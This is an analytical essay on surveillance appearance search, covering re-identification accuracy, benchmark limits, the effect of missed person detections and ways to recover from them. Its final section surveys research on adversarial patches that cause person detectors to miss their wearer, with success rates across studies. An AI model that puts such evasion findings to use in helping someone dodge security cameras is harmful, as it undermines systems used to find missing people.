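*Attribute search*, like search by example, depends on a person crop. *Hash-based Appearance Search* (Alcock, Azizabadifarahani and colleagues, 2020), an Avigilon patent application, adds hair length, clothing type and pattern, footwear colour, and accessories such as a bag to the usual attributes of sex, age, hair colour and clothing colour. Its sample menu for clothing type contains only jeans, shorts or a skirt, a sweater and a T-shirt, so somebody looking for a yellow raincoat would have to choose "yellow" and leave the type open.

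In one method, the software derives each attribute from the feature vector it has already computed. It multiplies the vector by a table of random numbers to produce a list that in practice may have thousands or millions of entries, and keeps only the entries above a threshold.

The application uses the example "red shirt", with a list of four entries and a threshold of −1.0. The software processes three pictures that a person has checked and counts how often each position in the list passes the threshold. The counts, 3, 0, 2 and 1, become weights. A new crop passes in the first two positions, so it scores 3 + 0 = 3 out of a possible 6, and the software ranks crops by this score. Such a search needs only a set of examples, so a customer could in principle define new categories. The inventors mention "employee", with examples that differ in height, sex and clothing.

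*Face vectors* come from a smaller picture inside the person crop. Butt and colleagues describe software that computes a separate vector for each face it finds in images of people. The search can use this vector alone or together with the vector for the whole body. They suggest that ears could be used the same way. The 2023 patent proposes a combined vector from the best picture of a person's face and the best picture of their body. In these designs, if the system has no crop of a person, it has no face vector for them either. A system that runs a face detector on the whole frame would avoid this limitation but would still need a visible face.

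*Free-text search* relies on models trained on pictures and words together. OpenAI trained the best-known one, CLIP, on about 400 million images with captions. For each image in a batch, training raises the similarity to its own caption and lowers the similarity to all the others, and it does the same for each caption. The trained model gives sentences and pictures vectors in the same space, so the software can convert "child in a yellow raincoat" into a vector and rank the stored images by their similarity to it, as it does when the query is a crop.

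Such a model accepts any image, so the supplier can choose to index person crops or whole frames. With crops, as in Verkada's photo search, a free-text search can find only people the detector has found. With whole frames, it could in principle find the others too, but small figures would be hard to pick out. Google's SigLIP2, one of the models Balasubramanian tested, takes images of 256 × 256 pixels. If the software shrinks a 1,080-line frame to that size, a girl 41 pixels tall becomes about 10 pixels tall, and the rest of the scene dominates the vector. Cutting the frame into overlapping tiles would help but require many more vectors per frame.

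These models are also much better at finding a type of person than a particular person. SigLIP2, which was not trained for re-identification, performed poorly when Balasubramanian used its image vectors to match individuals across surveillance cameras.

### How often the match is right

Researchers test re-identification with a set of *query* crops and a *gallery* of other crops to search. *Rank-1 accuracy* is the share of queries for which the top result shows the right person. *Average precision* takes the whole list into account. For a query with K true matches in the gallery, it is

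AP = (1/K) · Σ P(k),

where P(k) is the share of correct results among the top k, and the sum covers only the positions k at which a true match appears. *Mean average precision*, or mAP, is the average over all queries.

If the girl has three other sightings and they appear in positions 1, 4 and 6, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/6. The average precision is 0.67, and the query counts as a success at rank 1. If the sightings appear in positions 2, 3 and 4, the average precision is almost the same, 0.64, but the query counts as a failure at rank 1. An operator who looks at a whole page of thumbnails would find either list equally useful. Somebody rebuilding a route needs all the sightings, so mAP is usually more informative than rank-1 accuracy.

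#### Familiar cameras and the same clothes

Results are very good when people don't change clothes between sightings and the network has trained on images from the same cameras. The most common test is Market-1501, which uses images from six cameras on a university campus in Beijing. According to *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (2026), it has 3,368 queries and a gallery of 15,913 images, of which 2,798 are distractors that match no query. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports a rank-1 accuracy of 96.5 percent and an mAP of 92.5 percent on this test.

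MSMT17 is harder. Its images of 4,101 people come from 15 indoor and outdoor cameras, at different times of day and in different weather. The same model reached a rank-1 accuracy of 86.8 percent on this dataset, and *ReIDMamba* (2025) reports an mAP of 70.6 percent. So the top result is usually right, but some true sightings are well down the list.

Matching can work without a visible face or a colour image. Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026), in *MINER*, report results from a competition that used overhead sensors, from which faces are not visible. Their model achieved 99.8 percent rank-1 accuracy on colour images and 97.2 percent on depth images, which record only how far each point is from the sensor. People wore the same clothes throughout.

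#### A change of clothes

Accuracy drops sharply when people change their clothes. Nir and colleagues tested CLIP-ReID, a model for ordinary re-identification, on PRCC, a dataset in which each person appears in two outfits. The model's rank-1 accuracy was 17.5 percent.

One method selects training pairs in which the same person looks as different as possible, in different clothes and on different cameras, and pairs in which different people look alike. This makes clothing a less useful clue, so the network has to rely more on things like body shape. The table shows the results on four datasets, which *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) describes in more detail.

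| Image set | People | Images | Rank-1 (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRCC | 221 | 33,698 | 74.5 | 70.0 |
| LTCC | 152 | 17,119 | 60.2 | 34.4 |
| DeepChange | 1,121 | 178,407 | 66.8 | 27.7 |
| LaST | 10,862 | 228,156 | 83.0 | 50.4 |

On PRCC, the method scored 100 percent at rank 1 when clothes were unchanged, so the change of outfit accounts for all of its rank-1 errors on that dataset. DeepChange is the closest to real use, since its images come from a working surveillance system with 17 outdoor cameras. The top result was correct for two thirds of the queries, but an mAP of 27.7 percent means that most of a person's other sightings were mixed in with images of strangers. Nir and colleagues also trained a separate model for each dataset. A shopping centre could not easily do this, because it would need labelled pictures of its own visitors in several outfits.

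The missing girl has been gone for fifteen minutes, so she is almost certainly still wearing her raincoat. Changes of clothing matter much more in a search for someone over several days.

#### Unfamiliar cameras

Most customers buy a finished model that was not trained on images from their building. To measure the effect, Balasubramanian, of the company MoiiAi, tested 11 models on 9 image sets without further training. The table gives the mAP of CLIP-ReID trained on MSMT17 and of the smaller-input version of SigLIP2.

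| Test images | CLIP-ReID | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 (CLIP-ReID's training cameras) | 66.2 | 5.6 |
| DukeMTMC, American campus | 58.3 | 9.1 |
| Market-1501, Beijing campus | 50.6 | 5.7 |
| PKU-ReID, Beijing campus | 43.7 | 3.5 |
| CUHK03, Hong Kong campus | 39.8 | 2.8 |
| GRID, underground station | 38.6 | 4.6 |
| LaST, varied scenes and outfits | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| IUSReID, people in modest attire | 13.9 | 1.5 |
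| CelebReID, photographs of celebrities | 7.9 | 14.2 |

On other campuses and in the underground station, CLIP-ReID kept between about 60 and 90 percent of its score. The much lower figures for LaST and CelebReID reflect changes of clothing as well as new cameras. As Balasubramanian points out, SigLIP2 probably did better on celebrities because its web training images included many of the same people.

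The low score on IUSReID matters for any site where many visitors wear loose or covering clothes. However, the dataset also includes heavy occlusion and unusual angles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clothing.

A good benchmark score is weak evidence of how a model will perform elsewhere. OSNet, a small network, achieved an mAP of 83.6 percent on Market-1501 but 3.4 percent on MSMT17. To find out how well a product works in their own building, customers would have to test it there, with staff walking known routes.

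#### Benchmarks and working systems

Standard tests are also easier than real searches. *Benchmarking person re-identification datasets and approaches for practical real-world implementations* (2022) points out that they use ready-made crops and a gallery that always contains at least one correct match. In a real search, the girl may have left the building before the period the operator is searching. The software will still rank somebody first, and only the cut-off or the operator's judgement can show that none of the results is her.

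*A Systematic Evaluation and Benchmark for Person Re-Identification* (2016) came closer to operational conditions. The researchers took long recordings from six security cameras at a mid-sized airport, split each into 40 five-minute clips, and ran every clip through a prototype that detected and tracked people automatically. They kept people who appeared on only one camera, as a real system would. But the technology is ten years old, and the purpose was to build a realistic set of test images, so the study provides little evidence about how often guards using a current product find the right person.

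### Why a larger index produces more false matches

Searching more cameras or longer periods returns more false matches because the index contains more strangers. The number of true sightings depends on where the person went. Suppose a shopping centre has 100 cameras, each adds 1,500 entries to the index during a twelve-hour day, and one in 10,000 crops of strangers scores above the cut-off. A search of one day covers 150,000 entries and returns about 15 false matches. A search of thirty days covers 4.5 million and returns about 450. If both searches also return the same ten true sightings, those make up 40 percent of the first list and about 2 percent of the second.

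The ranking also gets worse, because with more strangers, one of them is more likely to look more like the query than the person's own next picture does. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews face recognition research showing that the scores of the best-matching strangers rise as the gallery grows, while the scores of true matches hardly change. In galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, rank-1 accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the gallery's size, so each doubling lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

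Re-identification by body seems to follow a similar pattern. *Pose-Driven Deep Models for Person Re-Identification* (2018) added up to 500,000 pictures of strangers, 100,000 at a time, to the Market-1501 gallery of 19,732. Accuracy fell throughout, most steeply with the first 100,000. A logarithmic rule would predict this, since the first step made the gallery six times as large and the last made it only about 1.2 times as large. Even the one-day index in the example is more than nine times the size of the original gallery, so a rank-1 accuracy of 96.5 percent on Market-1501 would probably not hold in the shopping centre, even with the same cameras.

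Operators can counter this by narrowing the search. The last fifteen minutes on all 100 cameras contain only about 3,100 entries, and at the same error rate fewer than one stranger would pass the cut-off. This is the main advantage of searching forwards from a confirmed sighting, and it makes a lost child relatively easy to find. A detective who knows only that a suspect visited last month has no such starting point, and can either look through hundreds of lookalikes or raise the cut-off, which would also remove some of the suspect's own sightings.

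## What a missed person does to the search

A detective who sets the similarity cut-off too high can lower it again, because the suspect's sightings are still in the index. But no setting on the search screen can bring back someone the detector missed. If the software doesn't label a person, it doesn't crop their image, and without a crop it can't compute a feature vector for the search to compare with the query. The result is the same for the operator whether the camera or the server's second check dropped the person.

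A stronger second check can only help with the crops it receives. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for images from mountain searches, in which a small detector proposed crops and a larger model on the ground rescored them. The larger model raised recall by about nine percentage points and removed at least a quarter of the false detections. But the small detector sent at most 16 crops per image, and these included the person in only 71 percent of cases, so no second model could have found the person more often than that. Without the cap, the limit would have been 81 percent, the share of cases in which the small detector had boxed the person.

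### An empty result

When the search returns no thumbnail of the girl from the north entrance, either she never went there or the camera filmed her without indexing her, and both look exactly the same on the screen. (She may also be in the index with a score below the similarity cut-off, which the operator can check by moving the slider.)

Face recognition has a related problem, since a search for someone who is not in the gallery still produces a best match. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes a way to catch this when the gallery holds several pictures of each person. A classifier uses the ranks of the top-ranked person's other pictures to predict whether the top match is genuine. One stated aim is to reduce wrongful arrests. An appearance index can't easily use the same method, because it doesn't record which entries belong to one person. Even a perfect version would show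 the operator only that the girl isn't in the index, not whether she had walked past the camera.

The results page could at least show how many moving objects the software left unclassified on each camera. If it showed four for the north entrance in the past fifteen minutes, the operator would know to watch that recording first. The count would leave out anyone the software never distinguished from the background.

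### How many cameras find the person

A simple model shows how much of a route the search recovers:

cameras found = cameras passed × chance of being indexed × chance of being matched once indexed

In a hypothetical example, a person passes 10 cameras and spends 50 frames in front of each, a little over three seconds at 15 frames per second. The detector performs very badly on this person, finding them in only 10 percent of frames. Once a camera has indexed them, the search matches that sighting 85 percent of the time.

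Suppose first that one detection is enough for an index entry and that the detector has an independent 90 percent chance of missing the person in each frame. The probability that it misses the person in all 50 frames is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so the camera indexes the person 99.5 percent of the time. The search then finds the person on about 8.5 cameras (10 × 0.995 × 0.85), almost as many as if the detector never missed.

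Suppose the software needs five detections before it accepts a track as a person. The chance of getting at least five in 50 frames is about 57 percent, and the search finds the person on 4.8 cameras on average. If the five detections had to be in consecutive frames, the chance would drop to about 1 in 2,400.

In the third case, a single detection is again enough, but the frames are no longer assumed to be independent, since the same counter or dark corner can cause misses in consecutive frames. If the 50 frames give only three independent chances to detect the person, the chance of an entry is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, and the search finds 2.3 cameras on average.

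The next table repeats the calculation for other detection rates. It gives the average number of cameras found out of ten.

| Detected per frame | One detection enough | Five detections needed | Three independent looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 8.5 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 7.4 |

The effect of a per-frame miss rate on a search therefore also depends on how many detections the search needs. If it needs five, a drop in the per-frame detection rate from 20 to 5 percent cuts its coverage from nearly the whole route to less than one camera. If it needs only one, the same drop reduces coverage by less than one camera.

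A rule that averages the scores, as in Avigilon's patent, behaves differently again. Suppose the person's scores average 0.40 and vary enough that one frame in ten reaches 0.60. Over 50 independent frames, the average will almost certainly lie between 0.33 and 0.47, so a camera that requires an average of 0.60 will almost never accept this person. A longer stay in view makes acceptance even less likely.

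In a search for a lost child, the last camera on the route matters more than the number of cameras. In the example's first case, the search has a 2 percent chance of missing the child at both of the last two cameras. The chance rises to 27 percent when five detections are needed and to 59 percent with three independent looks.

Under this model, an empty result may also be weak evidence that the person wasn't there. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the girl passed the north entrance, and the search returns nothing from that camera. If the camera works as in the first case, the probability that she passed it falls to 13 percent, and it makes sense to look elsewhere. In the second case it falls to 34 percent. In the third it falls only to 43 percent, so the operator has learned almost nothing, even though the screen looks the same in all three cases.

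Two simplifications make the model overstate how well the search works. It keeps the matching rate at 85 percent however often a person is detected, but someone detected in only one of 50 frames leaves a single crop, which may show half a body, while someone detected easily leaves many to choose from. It also treats the cameras as independent. Although a dark corner affects only one camera, a wheelchair or a large umbrella can hinder detection at all ten. The average of 4.8 cameras could therefore describe a group in which about half the people are almost fully traceable and the rest leave hardly any entries.

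### Tests that score detection and matching together

Ordinary re-identification tests supply images already cropped to each person, so a missed person can't affect the score. *Person-search* benchmarks start from whole video frames, so the software has to find people before it can rank them, and the gallery consists of whatever its detector returned. Zhang, Zheng and Bai (2023), in *Towards Fully Decoupled End-to-End Person Search*, describe the usual rule, under which a result counts as correct if it shows the right person and its box overlaps the reference box with an IoU above 0.5.

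#### The first large test

*Person Re-identification in the Wild* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced PRW, one of the first large benchmarks, built from ten hours of video from six cameras at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The researchers drew 43,110 boxes around pedestrians in 11,816 selected frames and identified 932 people. The test has 2,057 queries from 450 of those people, with at most one per person per camera. The researchers drew the query boxes by hand because they reasoned that a user could do this in practice. The gallery contained between 100,000 and 500,000 boxes, depending on the detector and its threshold.

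They then varied how many boxes per frame the detector contributed. With the ACF detector, mAP was 16.6 percent at an average of three boxes per frame, 17.5 at five and 17.0 at ten. With LDCF, it was 17.5, 18.3 and 17.7. The test frames contain about 4.1 people each, so three boxes per frame must leave out at least a quarter of them, and the person sought may be among those. Beyond a certain point, extra boxes contain mostly background and badly cropped strangers, which compete with the true sightings. *Pose-Driven Deep Models for Person Re-Identification* also found on PRW that accuracy tended to fall when the gallery included every detection. The best number of boxes depends on the detector, though, and with the older DPM, mAP was still rising at ten boxes (17.2, 18.8 and 19.2).

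The differences are small because matching was weak in 2016. Even the best combination ranked the right person first for only 48.3 percent of queries, which means many of the people the detector missed would have ranked low anyway.

Zheng and colleagues countered the fall by multiplying each similarity score by the detector's confidence in the box. With LDCF, mAP then stayed at 18.3 percent when the number of boxes rose from five to ten. This is a sensible way to push background down the list, but it also lowers the scores of real people detected with low confidence. In the earlier example, the similarity to the query was 0.96 for the girl's crop at the escalator and 0.80 for the other child's. If the detector gave the half-hidden girl a confidence of 0.41 and the other child 0.90, the weighted scores would be 0.39 and 0.72, and the wrong child would rank first. Zhang and colleagues found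 that the weighting helped one of their three detectors on PRW, raising mAP from 47.9 to 49.0 percent, and hurt the other two.

The 2016 study also found that a badly placed box harms the search, though less than a missed person does. A detector that combined DPM with a neural network ranked only fourth in average precision at an IoU of 0.5, but it was by far the best at 0.7 and gave the most accurate searches. The best detectors found around 90 percent of people at 0.5 and around 60 percent at 0.7. Many boxes that counted as detections at 0.5 must therefore have cut off part of the person or included a lot of background, giving the matcher a poorer crop.

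#### Recent results

Detection is much better now and no longer limits the search on these benchmarks. In *Sequential End-to-end Network for Efficient Person Search*, Li and Miao (2021) tested one trained network twice, computing the feature vectors from its rough early proposals and then from its final boxes. On PRW, the final boxes raised mAP from 43.6 to 44.7 percent while detection recall hardly changed (93.8 and 93.7 percent), so the gain came from better crops.

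The table adds their result on CUHK-SYSU, a set of 18,184 street photographs and film images, and experiments by other researchers who changed the detector or its training. Each row gives the percentages before and after the change.

| Study | Test | Change | Detection recall | Search mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Miao | CUHK-SYSU | Vectors computed from final boxes, not rough proposals | 92.6 → 90.9 | 91.7 → 92.5 |
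| Zhang and colleagues | CUHK-SYSU | Detector kept training while the matcher trained | 94.0 → 86.1 | 92.1 → 92.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PRW | The same | 97.6 → 95.1 | 47.9 → 48.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | PRW | Standard detector replaced by their own | 97.6 → 98.1 | 61.8 → 62.0 |

The last row comes from *Leveraging Prior Knowledge of Diffusion Model for Person Search* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system built on a network originally trained to generate images. On PRW the system finds 98.1 percent of people and puts the right person first for 91.0 percent of queries, but its mAP is only 62.0 percent, so nearly all of the remaining error comes from matching.

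The second row is the oddest, because the detector lost eight people in every hundred and the search results did not get worse. A slightly better matcher may have made up for some of the loss. The lost people were also probably mostly not the ones being searched for. CUHK-SYSU has reference boxes for many people without an identity label, who never serve as queries and may well be smaller or less visible. A result from Kim and colleagues supports this second explanation. Their system reaches a search mAP of 97.8 percent on this test with a detection recall of 94.4 percent, so the people in the queries must have been easier to detect than the average person in the pictures.

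Search still depends on detection, because in the model the number of cameras found is proportional to the chance that the person is indexed. If that chance is already 98 percent, perfect detection could add only about 2 percent to the number, and improving the matcher is a better use of effort. If it is 27 percent, perfect detection would nearly quadruple the number.

The benchmarks also don't test detection very hard. The detectors were trained on frames from the same six cameras that supply the PRW test. Kim and colleagues report an average precision of 94.7 percent for the smallest quarter of the boxes on PRW, against 94.8 percent overall. *Deep Learning Prototype Domains for Person Re-Identification* (2016) found that replacing detected boxes with the reference boxes improved accuracy much less on PRW than on CUHK-SYSU, and suggested that this was because a detector had produced some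 of PRW's reference boxes. Zheng and colleagues, however, describe the boxes as drawn by hand. If a detector did help, the reference boxes may favour that detector and leave out some of the people it missed.

A benchmark also gives little information about whether a detector keeps missing the same person. If it misses 2 percent of sightings, the misses could be spread evenly over everyone, which would do little harm, or they could include every sighting of one person in fifty, who would then be missing from the index. Recall is the same in both cases.

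### Finding someone who is not in the index

The recorder usually stores the video whether or not the detector found anyone in it, so the operator can often find the sighting another way. The other search methods differ in how much they depend on a person label.

#### Watching the recording

An operator can still look for a missed person by watching the video. Fifteen minutes from 100 cameras is 25 hours of footage, which is too much to watch when a child is missing. Fifteen minutes from four exit cameras takes an hour to watch, or less if the operator plays the four videos side by side. A map of the building and a confirmed last sighting help with this as much as they help with the appearance search.

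Motion search shortens the job without using labels, and some products with appearance search include it. Motorola Solutions' *ACC 7.12 datasheet*, for the video management software that runs Avigilon's search, lists four separate search tools. They look for motion, events, people or vehicles that the software has classified, and changes in the background of the scene, which users browse as thumbnails. A person the detector missed would not appear in the classified-object tool or Appearance Search, but motion and thumbnail search could still lead to them. Poor contrast, such as white clothes against snow, can cause both motion search and the detector to fail.

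#### Running a better detector over the same video

A second detector may find people whom the first one missed. The clearest recent evidence comes from rescue work. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors that look for whatever a text prompt names. It ran them on images containing 20,895 people, first with the prompt "person" and then with other wordings. For one detector, GroundingDINO, adding clothing to the prompt recovered 23.4 percent of the people it had missed, and no other wording recovered more than 16.0 percent. After further training, the best figure was 26.8 percent, which still left about three quarters of the missed people undetected. A new wording can also lose people whom the first prompt found, so it makes sense to keep the results of both runs. Forest images differ greatly from those of a shopping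 centre, and changing the detector might recover more people than changing the prompt.

The main drawback is computing time. The network of Zhang and colleagues takes 64 milliseconds on one graphics card to detect the people in a frame and compute their vectors. At one frame per second, the last fifteen minutes from 100 cameras come to 90,000 frames, which would take about an hour and a half. The same fifteen minutes from only the four exit cameras would take about four minutes. A month of twelve-hour days from all 100 cameras would take 96 days. These times exclude video decoding, which Butt and colleagues considered too demanding for a server to do continuously for many cameras.

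Replacing the matcher is much easier than replacing the detector, because the software can use stored positions to cut every indexed crop out of the recording again and compute a new vector for it. A missed person has no stored position, so the software has to examine whole frames.

Whether a customer can re-analyse recorded video depends on the product. Veritone Track analyses video files after investigators have collected them, so running it again on the same files suits its design. In systems where the camera does the detection, upgrades usually apply to future video. Avigilon (2026) presents its recorder for older and other makers' cameras as a way to modernise a camera system. A customer who wants to re-analyse last week's recordings would need to ask whether the recorder can do that, since adding analytics to a live camera is a different task.

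#### Supplying a picture or drawing a box

An operator who can't click on a box around the girl may still have a way to start a search. Her father could have a photograph of her on his phone, or the operator could save a still from the recording. Several products accept such pictures, including Avigilon's ACC software and Verkada's. According to *Unity Video*, Motorola Solutions' datasheet for its cloud-managed system, a search can start from a description, an uploaded photo or an example in recorded video. A box drawn by hand around a person in a video frame would also work, as in the PRW queries.

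The upload repairs only the query. If five of the ten cameras on the girl's route never indexed her, the search still won't find her on those five. The upload helps when the toy shop's camera missed her and the others did not, but not when every camera missed her for the same reason.

The detector may also affect the query image. In Avigilon's patent, the software processes the supplied image the same way as the crops from the cameras, which in one version includes the server's check for people. If that check doesn't find the girl in the supplied picture, the picture would presumably fail as a query too.

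#### Searching for somebody else

An operator can still find a missed person by searching for someone who was with them. If the girl left with an adult whom the system did index, a search for that adult returns a sighting at the north entrance, and the girl is in the picture. The operator has to know about the adult first, perhaps from the escalator footage.

Li and Miao automated a related idea. Their program compares the whole group in the query image with the whole group in each of the best-matching gallery images, and chooses the pairing of people with the highest total similarity. If the girl's crop looks most like her companion's crop in the second picture, the program can still match the girl to her own crop, because pairing the companion's two crops as well gives a higher total. This improves matching among people the detector has found, but it can't match the girl in a picture where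 the detector missed her.

#### Faces

A product called a face search may still depend on the person detector. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026) describes a system for monitoring crowds at mass gatherings, in which relatives can upload a photograph of a missing person. The software compares the photograph with faces from the cameras and, when it finds a match, sends a notification with the picture and location to every user of the app at the event. It takes those faces from boxes drawn by a general detector, so it can't compare the face of anyone the detector misses. In a test on 200 pairs of images with crowd-like occlusion and lighting, the face matcher found 81 percent of true matches. Missed detections would cause further losses that this figure doesn't include.

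A system that detects faces across the whole frame could index someone whose body is hidden behind a counter, provided they face the camera. Unity Video users can fill face watch lists with uploaded pictures or faces from recordings. Buyers who count on face search as a fallback should find out whether it covers whole frames or only person boxes. They can test this by having someone stand behind a screen with only their head showing.

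#### Searching without boxing everyone first

Some research systems never build an index of people. Zheng and colleagues describe an early method that slid a window across each frame and compared every position with the query. It ran on sets of at most 214 frames, and they doubted that it would be efficient on large ones. Li and Miao describe later designs in which the query guides the search, for instance by repeatedly shrinking the area in which the person could be. These designs can use the girl's appearance to find her, whereas a general detector must first recognise her as a person. The query-guided designs have to process the video again for every query, so they cannot search a large site in seconds, but they might suit a second attempt on a few cameras.

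Free-text search is the commercial counterpart if the supplier indexes whole frames and not person crops, though it tends to lose small figures.

### Which searches stop and which only slow down

When a camera films someone but the detector never labels them as a person, the effect on the search depends on what the system stores and whether anyone can go back to the video. The table sorts the main designs by this effect.

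| Design | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Live alert when a similar person appears | Stops | Nothing in time for the alert to be useful |
| Index of person crops, no recording kept | Stops | Other cameras on the route |
| Index of person crops, recording kept | Search stops, investigation slows down | Watching, motion search, a second detector |
| Index of all detected objects | Weakens if the label is wrong, stops if there is no box | As above |
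| Low-scoring crops stored or checked again | Weakens | Entries with poorer crops |
| Face search on whole frames | Little effect if the face is visible | Sightings from the front |
| Analysis of collected video files | Slows down | Another run with a different detector |
| Motion search or whole-frame text search | Little direct effect | Long lists and weak matches |

Most of the appearance-search products described so far belong in the third row. Avigilon's Alta Video belongs partly in the fourth, because its "Any object" option includes detections with the wrong label. Veritone Track belongs in the seventh. The padded crops in Avigilon's patent are an example of the fifth, but only for people the camera has already tentatively classed as human.

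A missed detection is hardest to recover from in a live alert system. An operator searching recorded video knows that the girl is missing, and can watch the recording when the results look incomplete. A guard relies on the alert to learn that a man banned from the shopping centre has arrived. If the camera doesn't index the man, no alert goes off, and nobody has a reason to check the recording.

The same is true of recorded video when nobody suspects a gap. A police team that trusts the search results will spend its time in the wrong part of the building, and a ten-minute delay can matter a great deal when the missing person is a small child. If the investigation begins weeks later, the footage may be gone, because recorders typically overwrite their oldest video when they run out of space. Once the footage from the north entrance has been overwritten, even a better detector cannot find the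 girl.

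## How reliably person detection has been made to fail

Poor light, distance and a counter in front of the legs make detectors miss people. Researchers have also caused misses deliberately with an *adversarial pattern*, a printed or worn image computed to lower the detector's person score for whoever it covers. The lower score can keep that person out of the index.

How often a pattern defeats person detection varies widely between studies. The success rate depends mostly on whether the researchers tested the pattern on the detector it was designed to fool, and whether they filmed it in a real scene or pasted it into photographs with software. The highest rates come from pasted patterns tested on the detector they were designed to fool.

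### The first test on people

Earlier experiments in fooling detectors had used objects such as stop signs, which all look alike. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, were by their own account the first to try this with people, who differ in build, clothing and posture. They attacked YOLOv2, a detector whose inner workings they could inspect.

The test used Inria, a set of photographs that mostly show pedestrians at full length. The researchers first ran the detector on the unaltered pictures and treated its boxes as the correct answers, so recall started at 100 percent by definition. Software then pasted the pattern onto each person, with random changes in size, angle and brightness, and the detector ran again with a threshold of 0.4. Recall fell to 26 percent, compared with 87 percent for a patch of random noise. Covering part of the body therefore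 accounts for about 13 of the 74 points lost, and the computed pattern for the rest.

Two other versions were less effective at hiding people, leaving recall at 39 and 78 percent. Some patterns made the detector label a person as a different object, in one case a teddy bear. A search that covers every detected object, like Alta Video's "Any object" option, could still return such a person under the wrong label.

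Thys and colleagues also printed a pattern and filmed people holding it. They judged that it worked "quite well" but published no measurements. Its effect depended on where it was on the body, and it did not carry over well to Faster R-CNN, which has a very different design. They still expected that a print on a T-shirt could make its wearer virtually invisible to cameras using YOLO. Much of the later work has tried to achieve this.

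### Known and unknown detectors

A person walking through a shopping centre usually doesn't know which detector its cameras use, so a pattern meant to hide them may have to work on detectors it wasn't designed for. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) computed a pattern against YOLOv2, pasted it into the Inria photographs and tested it on seven other detectors. The table gives the average precision for people, with each detector's result on the unaltered photographs set at 100.

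| Detector | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (known) | 92.2 | 16.3 |
| YOLOv5n | 91.9 | 33.9 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.8 | 44.2 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.7 | 66.5 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.5 | 69.1 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.4 | 77.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 71.1 |
| DETR | 77.7 | 50.6 |

The pattern lost most of its effect as the five YOLOv5 models increased in size. It lowered the largest model's performance by only about 11 points more than noise did. This trend is a drawback for systems in which a small program in the camera decides first and a larger network on the server checks only what the camera sends. DETR's performance fell considerably, but nearly half of that loss may come from having part of the body covered rather than from the pattern itself, since noise alone lowered it by 22 points.

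Other results are more favourable to the attacker. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) also tested pasted patterns, using eight detectors. They describe an attacker who can't see inside the detector, but their main figures come from patterns computed against the same detector they were tested on. On Inria, these patterns cut average precision to 0.9 percent for YOLOv2, about 7 percent for the more recent YOLOv8 and YOLOv9, and 28.4 percent for Faster R-CNN. When the researchers computed a pattern against one detector and tested it on another, average precision was still below 45 percent for every pair, far lower than most of the figures for unknown detectors in the table above.

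Attacks can fail even when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, collected 94 patterns made by 13 methods against 11 detectors that the attacker knew. Without any defence, the patterns left average precision for people at 30.7 percent overall, ranging from 4.6 percent for Deformable DETR, a successor of DETR, to 65.1 percent for YOLOv7. The patterns that work best on detectors tend to be ones a guard would notice. Three conspicuous kinds lowered average precision to between 34 and 44 percent, while two kinds designed to look natural left it above 70 percent.

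#### Why the scores disagree

Three groups have tested the 2019 design against YOLOv2, with very different results. On Inria, Yan and colleagues measured an average precision of 5.7 percent, and Bagley and colleagues measured 25.0 percent. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.3 percent, averaged over eight other image sets, mostly street scenes, compared with 81.7 percent for random noise. On unfamiliar images, then, the pattern barely did better than noise, even against the detector it was made for. Part of the reason is that most patterns are trained on small images in which people fill much of the frame, and they work poorly on high-resolution images in which people are small, as in much surveillance footage.

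Cao and colleagues also found a problem with the usual measure, which requires an IoU of at least 0.5. A pattern can cause the detector to draw several small boxes on one person, or a single box around the head and shoulders, and the measure counts both as failures. In some of their examples, average precision fell almost to zero even though every person still had a box and so could still be indexed.

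They therefore counted a person as hidden only if no box touched them. By this measure, their own pattern succeeded in an average of 54 percent of images, over seven sets of street scenes and detectors other than the one they had computed it against. That figure overstates how many people disappeared, because an image counted as a success if even one person in it had no box. A patch of noise already achieved between 16 and 23 percent in a similar comparison.

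### Filmed tests

A camera films a printed pattern through a lens, from some distance and at an angle, and compresses the picture before it reaches the detector. The next table lists the filmed tests in these four studies. The studies used different measures, so the last column can't be used to rank them.

| Study | What the camera filmed | Distance | Angle | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
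| Bagley and colleagues | Life-size cardboard figures with the pattern on a screen | 2 to 9 m | Up to 45° to the side, 20° up or down | Lower scores in most positions, fading unevenly with distance |
| Zheng and colleagues (2025) | Printed patterns, 540 frames | 3 to 9 m | Up to 90° to the side | Average precision 60 percent close up, 85 percent at 9 m |
| Yan and colleagues | Volunteers, 20 trials per position | 0.5 to 1.5 m | Up to 30° to the side | High success, most consistent facing the camera |
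| Cao and colleagues | A person standing still, from an approaching car | 20 m to contact | Facing the camera | Undetected for up to 2.3 seconds |

Bagley and colleagues used the cardboard figures to repeat exactly the same pose with different patterns. They then tried real people, and the patterns failed in most cases when the person turned or changed position. They also filmed the pattern against detectors it had not been computed for, which is the case closest to a stranger walking past a commercial camera. The pasted tests had suggested a moderate effect, but the filmed results "were not good enough to be reported".

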